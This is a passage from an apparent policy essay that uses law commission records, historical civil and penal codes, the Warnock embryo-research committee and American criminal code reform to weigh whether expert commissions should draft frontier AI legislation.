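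The UK Parliament then passed the *Law Commission Act 2009* to put public pressure on ministers to respond. It requires the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament every year on which proposals the government has implemented and which it has not, with reasons for any refusal. It also allowed the Commission and the government to agree a protocol, which came into force in March 2010. Under the protocol, a department must give an interim response to a report within six months and a full one within a year. Before a project can start, the responsible minister must declare "a serious intention to take forward law reform" in that area.

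There is no penalty for breaching the reporting duty. Teasdale found that the ministry published nothing for 2018–19 to 2020–21, and the February 2026 report was only the tenth. Some entries said very little. In 2006, the Commission proposed reforming how landlords end leases when tenants default. In successive reports, the ministry told Parliament that the government would respond early in 2011, then that it would decide in 2014, 2015, 2016 and finally "in due course". Twenty years later, the Commission still lists part of its 2006 report as pending.

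The overall rate hardly changed. Teasdale's table shows 68% in March 2010, a peak of 69% two years later and 64% in 2021. The rate is now 65%. A cumulative rate moves slowly, so the newer reports are more informative. Governments have so far implemented, at least in part, 26 of the 51 reports published from 2010 to 2019. Jolley cautions that nobody can isolate the protocol's effect with so few cases, in years that also included a recession, a coalition government and Brexit. The rate might have fallen further without the protocol, but the figures give no sign of a return to the success of the early decades.

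### Counting differently in Scotland and elsewhere

Scotland's rate seems to be much higher. Teasdale uses the Scottish commission's annual reports to put it at 84% in 2021, with 159 of 190 reports implemented at least in part. He cites a rate of about 70% for Ireland.

The Scottish Law Commission's *Implementing legislation*, a public table of its reports from number 124 onward, shows a lower rate. Of the 100 reports listed, Scottish or UK ministers have implemented 56 fully and 7 partly, and are implementing another 4. The table includes consolidations and repeals, which rarely meet opposition and which the English total leaves out. Without them, the share implemented is a little over 60%, close to the English share. Earlier reports, which the table omits, presumably account for much of the remaining difference from 84%.

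The Scottish table also has no category for rejection, so a report that ministers will never act on stays "pending". The two commissions publish some reports jointly, which makes the effect easy to see:

| Joint report | English list | Scottish list |
|---|---|---|
| Level crossings | Accepted but will not be implemented | Pending |
| Carriage of goods by sea | Implemented (1992 act) | Pending |
| Regulation of health professionals | Accepted | Pending |

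Comparing rates between countries is therefore weak evidence about whose experts draft better, partly because countries choose topics differently. California's commission studies subjects that the legislature has approved or referred to it, according to a resolution in the California Legislature, while in England ministers approve them. A legislature that has asked for a proposal probably has more reason to pass it. Scottish ministers recently promised a program of Commission bills and introduced five in one parliamentary session, but then withdrew the one on commercial leases, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

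### Automated vehicles

The commissions' closest precedent for frontier AI is their joint work on self-driving vehicles. The UK government asked for it in March 2018, three months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The English and Scottish commissions consulted on safety and legal liability in November 2018, on driverless taxis and buses in October 2019, and on a complete regulatory scheme in December 2020. Their final report, in January 2022, made 75 recommendations but included no draft bill, so the government's drafters wrote the text afterwards. Ministers introduced the Automated Vehicles Bill in November 2023, and it became law in May 2024.

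The Act kept the report's main structure. A vehicle can count as self-driving only after the government has authorized it, and a company must be responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Companies commit a crime if they hide safety information from the regulator, and marketing that makes a driver-assistance feature sound like self-driving is an offence too. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

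Parliament's most important change was to the required level of safety, which the commissions had treated as a political decision and left to ministers. The bill as introduced required only that automated vehicles make the roads safer overall. Under pressure from peers, the government amended it in the Lords so that the safety principles must also aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Christiano recommends a similar division of work, in which experts design the regulatory system and elected politicians choose the level of risk. The government also added provisions of its own, including a power to make local authorities supply their traffic rules in digital form.

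The Act leaves much of what companies need to know to ministers, including the statement of safety principles, the detailed tests for authorization, the licensing of operators and the rules on sharing data. Ministers have to consult on these and make regulations. In June 2025 the government said it wanted the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Both commissions still describe the report as in the process of implementation, a status that the English count includes in its 171 successes.

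If the government keeps to that date, the regime will start working about nine years after the request. That is slow for frontier AI, although the commissions took less than half of that time. Drafting rules for vehicles was also easier in one respect, because anyone can count crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. A drafter who wants an AI model to be "as safe as" something has no such benchmark for a rare catastrophe. The parts of the scheme that don't depend on a benchmark would transfer more easily, such as making a named company responsible for the system and making it a crime to conceal safety data.

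### Digital assets

A second technology project became law faster because it attempted less. English law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property, roughly physical things and rights enforceable in court, and crypto-tokens fit neither well. The Commission recommended in 2023 that the law accept a further category, and published a draft bill in 2024. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 received royal assent on 2 December 2025, having gone through the Lords procedure for uncontroversial bills.

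The Act's single operative section provides that a thing can be the object of property rights even if it belongs to neither traditional category, and it leaves courts to decide case by case which digital assets qualify. This fits Schwartz and Scott's prediction about abstract rules, but the vagueness was a deliberate response to a technology that might change, and it does little harm when the worst result is an uncertain lawsuit over tokens. An equally open rule on the release of dangerous models would leave the first real decision to a court, after the harm had occurred.

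### What goes into the rate

The protocol filters topics before any proposals are counted. If a commission may begin only when a minister already intends to reform the area, a high implementation rate partly reflects the minister's intentions. The filter also excludes good projects. The Commission proposed work on sentencing law for its 2011 program, but the Lord Chancellor declined to support it. The Commission included the project in its next program and reported in 2018, and Parliament enacted a new Sentencing Code in 2020.

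Funding also affects which proposals become law. The Ministry of Justice was cutting the Commission's core funding from about £4 million in 2010 to a forecast £1.9 million in 2019–20, and other departments made up the difference by paying for particular projects. The ministry expected departments to implement the proposals they had paid for. Jolley doubts this, and his best example is the 2007 report on cohabiting couples. A department paid for that work, but no government has given a final answer on it, while three reports from the year before, all paid for from core funding, were implemented. Core funding has since risen to £5.16 million. Ministers also change faster than projects finish. Four were responsible for the Commission's work on fees in retirement housing between 2016 and 2019.

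The implementation rate counts every report once, whether it abolishes a minor offence or rewrites the law of wills, and it doesn't measure how well the proposed law would work. Ministers turned down a 2009 report on crimes committed while drunk partly because they thought its new test would be no clearer than the old one. If they were right, the refusal benefited the public even though it lowered the rate. A better measure of quality would be how often courts and later parliaments had to correct the acts that implemented the reports.

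About half of the Commission's recent reports have become law, which is not obviously worse than the record of the departments it competes with. There are about two bids for every slot in a session of Parliament, so roughly half of the departments' own bids fail too. This is only a loose comparison, because both departments and the Commission's sponsors can bid again the next year.

For frontier AI, the larger obstacle may be getting permission to start a project. Jolley notes that a minister's undertaking is hardest to get when a commission is anticipating a future problem or when several departments share responsibility, and catastrophic risk from AI meets both conditions. The Commission has approached AI through subjects for which a department is already responsible. It published a discussion paper on AI and the law in July 2025, and its current program includes product liability and automated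 decisions by public bodies.

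## Case histories: codes and statutes first written by commissions

An implementation rate shows little of how a legislature changed a draft's wording. The five histories below fill in some of that detail by following drafts into law. Four concern codification, which means writing the whole law on a subject into one ordered text. The fifth concerns research on human embryos, where the science was new and people disagreed about the ethics.

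### The French Civil Code

French revolutionaries first tried to write a civil code inside the legislature. Jean-Jacques-Régis de Cambacérès, a deputy, brought three drafts to the assemblies between 1793 and 1796, and none became law. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in November 1799, and in August 1800 he gave the job to four senior lawyers: François Tronchet, Jean Portalis, Félix Bigot de Préameneu and Jacques de Maleville. They finished in about five months, partly by borrowing from the earlier drafts. The government sent the text to the higher courts for comment. The Council of State, whose members Bonaparte appointed, then revised it, often with him presiding.

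Under the constitution of 1799, neither chamber of the legislature could amend a bill. The Tribunat, with 100 members, could debate it and recommend a yes or a no, and the Corps législatif, with 300, then voted without speaking. The Senate chose the members of both chambers from lists of notables, so citizens had not elected them directly. Even so, in December 1801 the Tribunat opposed the first part of the code by 65 votes to 13, and the Corps législatif rejected it by 142 to 139. The Tribunat then opposed the second part, on civil rights.

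Some tribunes disliked Bonaparte more than they disliked the code, but they also had good objections. The second part of the code limited foreigners' right to inherit in France and kept "civil death", a punishment that took away a convict's property and dissolved his marriage. France dropped the inheritance limits in 1819 and civil death in 1854. A chamber with the power to amend could have removed both at the start.

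Bonaparte withdrew the bills in January 1802 and changed the legislature. A fifth of the members had to leave that year, and the constitution didn't specify which ones. The Senate removed opponents of the government, including the writer Benjamin Constant and the Tribunat's first president, Pierre Daunou. The government also began showing its drafts privately to a small group of tribunes, who could suggest changes before the formal vote. The rest of the code then passed easily as 36 separate laws, which became a single text on 21 March 1804.

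The code is still in force after 222 years, but later legislators have rewritten much of it. A wife's duty to obey her husband lasted until 1938, and the government replaced most of the contract law in 2016. The rules on liability for accidents have changed much less. They originally filled five short articles, which courts extended to cover railways and cars. Portalis had defended this kind of drafting, arguing that a code cannot foresee every case, so it should state principles and leave the details to judges. The French drafters therefore chose abstract rules deliberately, not because of the kind of deadlock that Schwartz and Scott describe.

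### The German Civil Code

In 1874 the Bundesrat, which represented the state governments of the new German Empire, appointed eleven jurists to write a civil code. Six were judges, three officials and two professors. The best known was Bernhard Windscheid, who wrote the standard textbook on Roman law and served until 1883. The commission worked for thirteen years, mostly out of public view, and published its draft in 1888.

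Critics nicknamed the draft "little Windscheid". Otto von Gierke, a legal historian in Berlin, argued that it was too individualistic and ignored German social traditions. The Austrian jurist Anton Menger argued that it served people with property at the expense of those without. Its rule on leases illustrates both objections. A lease bound only the person who had agreed to it, so someone who bought a building could evict the tenants. This followed from Roman-law principles, but it would have badly hurt families renting in fast-growing cities.

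The government collected the criticism in six volumes, and at the end of 1890 the Bundesrat appointed a second commission. About half of its members were part-time, and they included landowners, business people and members of the Reichstag, the elected chamber, but no Social Democrats. This commission kept the first draft's structure and most of its rules. It simplified the language and reversed the rule on leases, so that a buyer of a property had to accept its existing tenants.

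The Reichstag received the bill in January 1896 and passed it on 1 July, by 222 votes to 48. Its members left the technical parts mostly alone and concentrated on what their voters would notice, such as marriage and the legal status of associations. They also allowed handwritten wills. One of the liveliest arguments was about whether hunting landlords had to pay for crops eaten by hares, and the Reichstag decided that they did not. Most of the votes against the bill came from the Social Democrats, who thought the code did too little for workers.

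The German Civil Code took effect on 1 January 1900 and still applies. East Germany replaced it in 1976, but it returned there with reunification in 1990. The law has changed more than the code's wording. In the Nazi period, for example, judges used the code's open clauses on good faith and good morals to deprive Jews of contractual rights without any change to the text.

### David Dudley Field's codes

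New York's constitution of 1846 called for commissioners to simplify court procedure. Under the system the state had inherited from England, plaintiffs had to fit their complaints into one of several fixed forms and could lose by choosing the wrong one. The legislature appointed three commissioners in 1847. David Dudley Field, a lawyer who had campaigned for reform for years, joined them that autumn. They reported in February 1848, and the legislature enacted their code in April. It replaced the old forms with a single kind of lawsuit, which began with a plain statement of the facts.

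The legislature then amended the code so often that it became hard to use, and in the late 1870s replaced it with one several times as long. By then many other states had copied the original.

In 1857 New York gave Field and two colleagues the much larger job of codifying the rest of the state's law, which took them eight years. The penal code, mainly the work of the former prosecutor William Curtis Noyes, became law in 1881, sixteen years after the commission finished. The civil code never became law. The legislature passed it in 1879 and again in 1882, but a Democratic governor vetoed it the first time and a Republican the second. New York City's bar association campaigned against it under James Carter, who argued that judges make better law by deciding real disputes one at a time than a commission can by guessing at future ones. Practising lawyers also had an interest in keeping the law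 they already knew.

California adopted a version of the same civil code in March 1872, after its own commissioners had adapted it, along with codes of criminal law and procedure. The Dakota Territory had adopted it earlier. Since the code failed only in the state that commissioned it, its quality can't be the main explanation. California was a young state with fewer precedents to defend and a less powerful bar. American states have since borrowed in the same selective way from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962.

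The California Civil Code is now 154 years old, but courts soon began to treat much of it as a summary of judge-made law that they could keep developing. In 1975 the state's supreme court changed the rule on who pays when an accident victim is partly to blame, although the code's section on the subject dated from 1872. Measuring a code's durability by the years until its repeal would miss such changes.

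### The Indian Penal Code

The British Parliament provided for a law commission in India in an 1833 act. The colonial government appointed its members, and Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician and historian, chaired it. His colleagues were often ill, so he wrote most of the penal code himself in about two years and submitted it in 1837. Judges and officials criticized and revised it over the next 23 years before it became law. The rebellion of 1857, after which the Crown took over from the East India Company, probably helped end the delay.

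The Legislative Council passed the Indian Penal Code in October 1860. All of the council's members were British, and Indians could not elect them or serve on the council. The code took effect in 1862 and remained in force in India until 1 July 2024. Versions of it still apply in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

The code's long survival is weak evidence that Indians accepted it. For its first 85 years they had no way to repeal it, and the colonial government used it against people who wanted that power. Macaulay's draft had made sedition a crime, the 1860 version left the offence out, and the government put it back in 1870. Mahatma Gandhi was imprisoned for sedition in 1922.

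Elected parliaments kept the code after independence and amended it dozens of times, which suggests some acceptance. But a parliament may keep a code it would never have written, because replacing it takes years and any error can free a criminal or convict an innocent person. In 2018 the Supreme Court decriminalized adultery and consensual gay sex, which the code's Victorian provisions had made crimes.

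Its replacement, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, was passed by an elected parliament after the home ministry appointed a committee of legal experts in 2020 to advise on it. The final bill went from introduction to passage in both houses in nine days in December 2023, while 146 opposition members were suspended. Both houses used voice votes, which leave no record of how each member voted. The new code also reuses much of the old wording. It has more input legitimacy than the code of 1860, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of the two legislatures would suggest.

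### The Warnock Committee

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The technique also produced spare embryos that scientists could study. In July 1982 the British government set up a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policy. In under two years it produced the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

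Ministers wanted members from the relevant professions and the country's religious traditions. Of the sixteen members, six were doctors, three worked in the law, two were social workers and one was a professor of theology. Only one, the biologist Anne McLaren, ran a laboratory that studied mammalian development. An AI commission on this model would have one machine-learning researcher. The committee heard from several hundred organizations and specialists and received 695 letters and submissions from the public.

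The members could not agree on when an embryo becomes a person, so they asked how the law should treat an embryo instead. Most thought that research should continue, under licence and with a time limit. They conceded that there was no obvious biological limit, because development is continuous and each stage depends on the one before, but they wanted an exact one to calm public anxiety. The British Medical Association proposed 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17, when the nervous system starts to develop. Others argued that an embryo that cannot feel pain needs no protection, which would have allowed a limit of about three weeks.

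Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, recounts that McLaren suggested tying the limit to the primitive streak. This is a line of cells that appears around the fifteenth day and marks the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. According to Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the members settled on it at a meeting on 9 November 1983. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* traces a 14-day limit back to an American ethics board in 1979.

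McLaren's expertise gave the limit a biological landmark, but it could not establish that an embryo matters more after the landmark than before. Cavaliere notes that critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary for this reason. She thinks they missed its purpose, which was to reach a compromise that people with incompatible views could live under. Any inspector can also check a limit in days against a calendar. A compute threshold is just as exact but much harder to check.

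The Department of Health & Social Security printed three signed dissents with the report, and half of the members signed at least one. Three members opposed all experiments on embryos. Four more accepted research on spare embryos but opposed creating embryos for research. If everyone else agreed with the main text, the committee voted 13 to 3 for some research but only 9 to 7 for creating embryos for it. Legislators could therefore see which recommendations rested on a narrow majority of unelected people, and could read the minority's arguments. The third dissent concerned surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. The majority wanted to ban all agencies that arrange it, but two members wanted to allow licensed non-profit ones. Parliament's 1985 act banned only commercial agencies, which was closer to the dissenters' position than to the majority's.

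### What Parliament did with it

Like the later report on automated vehicles, the Warnock report contained recommendations but no draft bill. When the Commons debated it in November 1984, the minister said he had come mainly to listen and did not expect full agreement, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The same day, an MP presented a petition from 2,962 constituents who wanted a ban on embryo research.

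Opponents of embryo research would probably have won a quick vote. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned it, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. The government consulted for several more years, while the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college ran a voluntary licensing scheme that applied the committee's limit. The government's own bill gave Parliament two versions of the main clause, one allowing research and one banning it, and the government let members vote by conscience instead of on party instructions. In 1990 the Lords voted to allow research by 234 to 80 and the Commons by 364 to 193.

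During the delay, scientists and patients organized. They promoted the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days, which Cavaliere describes as a political term as much as a scientific one. Days before the Commons vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The delay gave MPs time to learn about the subject, but much of their information came from people who wanted the research to go ahead. People who hope a long public debate will improve AI law should expect AI companies to use the time in the same way.

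The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the 14-day limit in statute and made it a crime to exceed it. It left decisions on individual projects to a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. This resembles the capped delegation in the economic models. To guard against capture, Parliament required that people from medicine and embryo research make up fewer than half of the regulator's ordinary members, and barred them from chairing it. *Meeting Mary Warnock* reports that when Warnock was asked years later what the committee had done best, she named the regulator and the 14-day rule.

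### Where the 14-day limit stands

The 14-day limit remains the law in Britain, and more than a dozen countries have written it into their own. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended raising it to a maximum of 30 days, which would require Parliament to change the law. Each project going beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit, which the regulator would enforce as a licence condition. The Council argues that the extra time would let scientists study how the brain and spinal cord begin to form, and could lead to fewer miscarriages and better IVF.

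A working group of experts oversaw the Council's review, which also drew on a public dialogue across the UK. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the dialogue, which included a citizens' summit of 110 people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the philosopher Anna Smajdor doubts that the dialogue settles much, because the participants were moved by the prospect of medical benefits and heard about those benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain. Lawmakers who depend on AI companies for evidence about AI models face the same problem.

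Smajdor also doubts that the 14-day rule ever restricted anyone much. Scientists could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days until 2016, when two groups reached 12 or 13. For its first quarter of a century the limit banned something nobody could do, and calls to extend it began soon after that changed. So its 36 years in law are weaker evidence of good drafting than they seem. Compute thresholds for AI apply in practice much sooner, because companies were training models above the European threshold within a few years of lawmakers setting it.

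The three members who opposed all embryo research warned in 1984 that any time limit would erode. It has not eroded in the more than forty years since. According to *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule*, Warnock thought it was too soon to extend the limit when researchers first came close to reaching it, because the public needed time to understand the research.

Other parts of the committee's work have aged worse. It recommended anonymity for sperm and egg donors, but Parliament ended this for new donors in 2005, and cheap DNA tests have since made anonymity hard to guarantee to any donor. *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* argues that the 1990 Act now needs fundamental reform because attitudes and technology have changed.

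### Reading the cases together

| Text | Time to draft | From draft to enactment | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Civil Code | 5 months | 3 years | Since 1804 |
| German Civil Code | 13 years | 8 years, including a second commission | Since 1900 |
| Field's procedure code | 10 months | 2 months | New York, 1848 to the late 1870s |
| Field's civil code | 8 years | 7 years (California) | California since 1873; never in New York |
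| Indian Penal Code | About 2 years | 23 years | 1862 to 2024 |
| Warnock's 14-day limit | 2 years | 6 years | In statute since 1990 |

Most of these drafters worked quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards, until someone with power wanted the text enough to push it through. Bonaparte did so by removing opponents, and in India a rebellion probably provided the motive. A commission can have a draft ready, but it can do little to create the political will to pass it. Delay would do more harm with frontier AI than it did with any of the codes, because French, German and Indian courts still had older law to apply in the meantime.

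In Germany and Britain, where elected legislators could amend freely, they focused on a few points that voters cared about and left most of the expert wording in place. This is close to Christiano's division of labor, although nobody in Germany seems to have planned it. In France, where the legislature could not amend, two bad rules survived for years after the tribunes had identified them.

The German case also suggests that a commission should hear from outsiders before it finishes. Eleven jurists accepted a rule on leases that tenants would have hated, and a second commission removed it only after a public outcry. Warnock's committee included members who disagreed from the start, and Parliament never sent its report back for redrafting.

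These cases are famous largely because their texts became law, which makes them a poor sample. Edward Livingston wrote a penal code for Louisiana in the 1820s, but the state never enacted it. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen drafted a criminal code for England in the 1870s, and a royal commission revised it. Parliament did not pass it, although Canada and New Zealand later used it. The Law Commission published another criminal code for England in 1989, but England still has no criminal code. A set of five cases that included these three would make expert drafts look unlikely to become law.

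The five cases also don't show what elected drafters would have written instead. Cambacérès's failures are the closest comparison, since he worked on the same subject in the same country a few years earlier. But he worked through war and the Terror, while the commission of 1800 had his drafts to copy from and a ruler who could purge the legislature. Its success may owe more to Bonaparte's power than to the merits of commissions.

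## Comparisons: the quality of the text and how long it lasts

American criminal law allows a fairer test than a handful of famous codes does. The 50 states, the federal government and the District of Columbia (D.C.) each have their own criminal code, and all 52 codes deal with much the same crimes in the same legal tradition. From the 1960s on, most states rebuilt their codes around a model written by experts, while the others kept the laws their legislatures had accumulated.

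### The Model Penal Code

Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, describe the typical American criminal code of 1951 as a collection of one-off statutes, each passed in reaction to a crime that had caught the public's interest. The 1948 revision of the federal code, which was considered a major reform, put the offences in alphabetical order.

The American Law Institute, whose working methods Schwartz and Scott criticized, usually writes organized statements of existing law. It judged criminal law too chaotic for such a statement, so it decided to write a model that states could copy. Columbia law professor Herbert Wechsler led the work from 1951. His advisers included judges, prison officials, psychiatrists, criminologists and specialists in English literature. The Institute's members debated new parts each year and approved the whole Model Penal Code in 1962.

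The Model Penal Code begins with principles that apply to every crime and defines a fixed set of terms for them, such as acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It then uses those terms to define the crimes, which it sorts into grades of seriousness. Schwartz and Scott's theory would have predicted a code closer to the status quo, unless subjects such as the definition of theft fall under the theory's exception for uncontroversial subjects.

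Robinson and Dubber list 34 states that enacted new codes between 1962 and 1983 under the influence of the Model Penal Code. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 29 states, and *How Criminal Code Drafting Form Can Restrain Prosecutorial and Legislative Excesses* (Robinson, Kussmaul and Sarahne, 2021) gives three-quarters of all states. The counts probably differ because states borrowed in different amounts. Most kept the "felony murder" rule, which treats a killing during another serious crime as murder, although the model rejected it. Few adopted the sections on prisons.

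State commissions often adapted the model before legislators voted on it, and Wechsler himself served on New York's. Drafts failed in at least eight states, including California and Michigan, and in Congress, where the Senate passed one version but the House did not.

### Scoring the codes

In 2000 Paul Robinson, Michael Cahill and Usman Mohammad scored all 52 codes on how clear, consistent and complete they were. The District of Columbia, whose code Congress wrote in 1901, came 45th, according to the Washington news site PoPville. The D.C. commission's examples make the low score plausible. The assault statute doesn't specify whether a person has to injure someone to be guilty, and no section defines when people may use force to defend themselves. Trying to damage property carries the same ten-year maximum as an assault that causes life-threatening injuries.

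The scorers were not neutral. Robinson has spent much of his career drafting criminal codes, and the scores reward clarity, consistency and completeness, which Wechsler's team was trying to achieve. A state that copied the model would therefore score well almost automatically. The ranking still has some value, because a law that doesn't define assault leaves judges to decide what it is, whatever one thinks of the model. But the scores cover only technical quality, and a code can be orderly and still punish adultery, as the Indian Penal Code did until 2018.

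Length is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on a scholar's taste. The Model Penal Code has 114 sections. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, counted the sections in five state codes in 2014 and 2016:

| State | Sections | New code under the model's influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 327 | Yes, in 1963 |
| South Carolina | 557 | No |
| North Carolina | 765 | No |
| Michigan | 918 | No, a draft failed |
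| Oklahoma | 1,232 | No, a draft failed |

Minnesota has the shortest code of the five, which fits the view that an expert model leads to tidier law, but its code is still almost three times as long as the model. The sample is weak because it has only five states and an organization that thinks America has too many crimes chose them. A state can also divide the same text into many sections or few. Finally, states chose whether to reform, and those whose legislators cared about orderly law were probably more likely to adopt the model and to maintain it.

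### What legislatures added

Illinois adopted its criminal code in 1961, borrowing from drafts of the Model Penal Code. The Illinois code had fewer than 24,000 words then and 136,000 in 2003, according to figures from Robinson and Cahill cited in Brown's *Rethinking Overcriminalization*. Robinson and Cahill's *The Accelerating Degradation of American Criminal Codes* (2005) reports that legislators added more than fifty new crimes in the 1980s, more than in the previous two decades combined, and more than seventy in the 1990s. Robinson and Cahill had led a project to rewrite the Illinois code, so they had some interest in showing that it needed rewriting. An independent count in NPR Illinois' *It's a Crime* (2001) points the same way, with 230 bills introduced that year to amend the state's criminal laws.

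Many of the new offences covered conduct that was already criminal. Illinois already had a general theft law that covered anything of value, but legislators added separate offences for stealing from libraries, from shops and for stealing delivery containers. The original code defined four states of mind, but later drafters used "maliciously", "designedly" and "wickedly and willfully", mostly without defining them, so courts had to guess whether these words meant something new.

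The penalties also became inconsistent. By 2005, someone who fired a gun toward an occupied building and hit nobody faced four to fifteen years in prison, while someone who recklessly killed a person faced two to five. In one case, a man with a criminal record pleaded guilty to five burglaries. A single burglary could have brought him up to 60 years, but a separate statute limiting the total sentence for several crimes cut his maximum to 28. The Illinois Supreme Court acknowledged in 2000 that this seemed anomalous but applied the law as written.

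Pennsylvania's record is similar. Its 1972 code had 282 provisions. By 2009 the number of offences in the code had more than doubled, and legislators had created another 1,600 crimes elsewhere in state law, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Crime and Incoherent Punishment*. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *More Law, Less Justice* (2023) quotes Robinson's averages since 1972 of 22 new crimes a year inside the code and 41 outside it. Spray-painting a tractor carried four times the punishment for spray-painting a car. Keeping an adult as a slave was graded the same as assaulting a sports official.

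Overlapping crimes also move power from legislators to prosecutors. Robinson, Kussmaul and Sarahne describe a Kentucky man with a previous conviction who was caught with an illegally altered shotgun. He faced two charges for possessing it and could have faced four if he had carried it hidden on school grounds. A prosecutor can threaten to bring every available charge, then offer to drop some in return for a guilty plea. More than 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, so this power matters more than it would in a system with many trials.

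### Why the amendments pass

Robinson and Cahill blame legislators' fear of looking "soft on crime". A vote on a library theft bill becomes a vote on whether members care about libraries, and nobody campaigns against the bill by arguing that it will confuse the theft law. Dawn Clark Netsch, a former Illinois state senator, described an "enormous, almost hydraulic pressure" to pass any criminal bill.

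A news story is often enough to start the process. An Illinois senator heard that a New York businessman had given money to jurors after his trial, and the state soon made such gifts a crime, though no one could remember a case in Illinois. Pennsylvania created a separate carjacking offence in 1993, the year after a notorious killing in Maryland, even though its robbery law already covered carjacking. Interest groups seem to have helped too. Robinson attributes Pennsylvania's harsher penalties for shoplifting to the state's retailers, but the chair of its Senate Judiciary Committee said that lobbyists were seldom behind such amendments.

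Waldron admired legislatures for settling disagreements in exact words, but legislators hardly argue about the words of bills like these. Legislative drafting offices could catch some of the conflicts. Robinson and Cahill would go further and create a standing commission of part-time experts with one or two staff lawyers. It would review each proposed crime, publish an analysis of its effects and supply wording that fits the code. If the commission publicly criticized a pointless bill, legislators could vote against it without seeming to favor criminals.

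Such a commission would only advise, but it would do so continuously. Frontier AI law will probably need something similar. After the first widely reported AI disaster, legislators will be under the same pressure to pass something quickly, and a bill they write in a few weeks may duplicate or contradict companies' existing duties.

### Voters and the penalties they choose

Brown thinks that scholars who complain about these amendments apply the wrong test. He would judge whether a state has too many crimes by what its people want, and by that test he considers the problem modest. Most bills to create crimes fail. Legislatures also repeal crimes and shorten sentences, as many did with laws on sex between consenting adults. Most state prosecutors are elected, and they rarely enforce silly laws. A duplicate theft statute forbids nothing that was legal before. So scholars may think the amendments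 damage the code while voters think the legislature is listening to them.

Pennsylvania provides a partial test. The judiciary committees of both its legislative chambers commissioned *Report on Offense Grading in Pennsylvania* (Robinson, 2009) to check the state's penalties. *The Modern Irrationalities of American Criminal Codes* (Robinson, Gaeta and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers asked residents to rate the seriousness of more than a hundred offences and compared their answers with the law. Residents thought 90 days in jail was enough for deleting worthless data from someone else's computer, but the law allowed seven years. They rated a pawnbroker's purchase of a stolen stereo as serious as petty theft, which carried at most two years, but the law allowed twenty for the pawnbroker.

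The survey weakens Brown's argument. The public supposedly wanted harsh penalties but chose milder ones when researchers asked about particular cases. The survey doesn't refute him, though, because democracies make law by voting, and people who judge an imaginary crime calmly may vote differently after a real one.

Brown's defense justifies the aims of the amendments better than their wording. Voters may well want longer sentences for burglars, but it is hard to imagine any of them wanted five burglaries to carry a lower maximum than one. A legislature can fix such errors without giving experts any say over how severe the law should be.

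### The District of Columbia

D.C. tried to replace its criminal code by combining expert drafting, public opinion and an elected legislature. The city council began the effort in 2006 and set up the independent Criminal Code Reform Commission in 2016. The commission's lawyers wrote the text and worked with an advisory group that had five voting members: the chief federal prosecutor for the city, its attorney general, the head of its public defender service (or their deputies) and two law professors. Together they held more than 50 public meetings. The commission gave written reasons for accepting or rejecting each suggestion and ran five surveys of residents to help set penalties. In March 2021 all five voting members approved the draft, even though they included both prosecutors and a public defender.

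The council passed the bill unanimously in November 2022, after raising some penalties and postponing the start to 2025. Mayor Muriel Bowser vetoed it in January 2023, saying she agreed with 95% of it but objected to shorter maximum sentences, especially for gun crimes. The council overrode her veto 12 to 1. Her administration had a non-voting seat in the advisory group, and the public defenders accused it of not even attending the meetings, according to DCist (2023).

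Congress can overturn any law that D.C. passes, but it had not done so for three decades. Republicans, who had just won the House after a campaign that stressed crime, attacked the new code for cutting the maximum sentence for armed carjacking from 40 years to 24, although D.C. judges were giving 15 years on average. The new code would have raised many other penalties. The Senate voted 81 to 14 to block the whole code in March 2023, with 33 Democrats in favor, and President Biden signed the measure, leaving the 1901 code in place.

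Residents of D.C. elect the council but have no voting member of Congress, so the body with the better claim to represent them lost. The case also shows a weakness of the up-or-down vote that the economic models leave out. Members of Congress could only block the code or let it stand. That protected the text from piecemeal changes, but it let an argument about a few criminal penalties defeat a 7,500-line bill.

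Similar rewrites had already failed in other states. In 2000 the governor of Illinois appointed a 33-member commission to rewrite the state's criminal code. It included no legislators, which a leading state senator publicly called a mistake. Prosecutors opposed the project from the start, and the next governor dropped it. In Kentucky, prosecutors withdrew from drafting a new code, and a change of governor also hurt the project. Delaware's attempt failed in 2018 after its attorney general objected to lower penalties.

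The reformers of the 1960s had much more success with legislatures. Robinson and Cahill point out that most states then had incomplete codes, so a new one let legislators extend their power, whereas a modern rewrite means undoing laws that they and their colleagues passed. If that explanation is right, a legislature is more likely to adopt an expert text on frontier AI now, while it has few AI laws of its own, than after it has passed dozens.

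### How long laws survive

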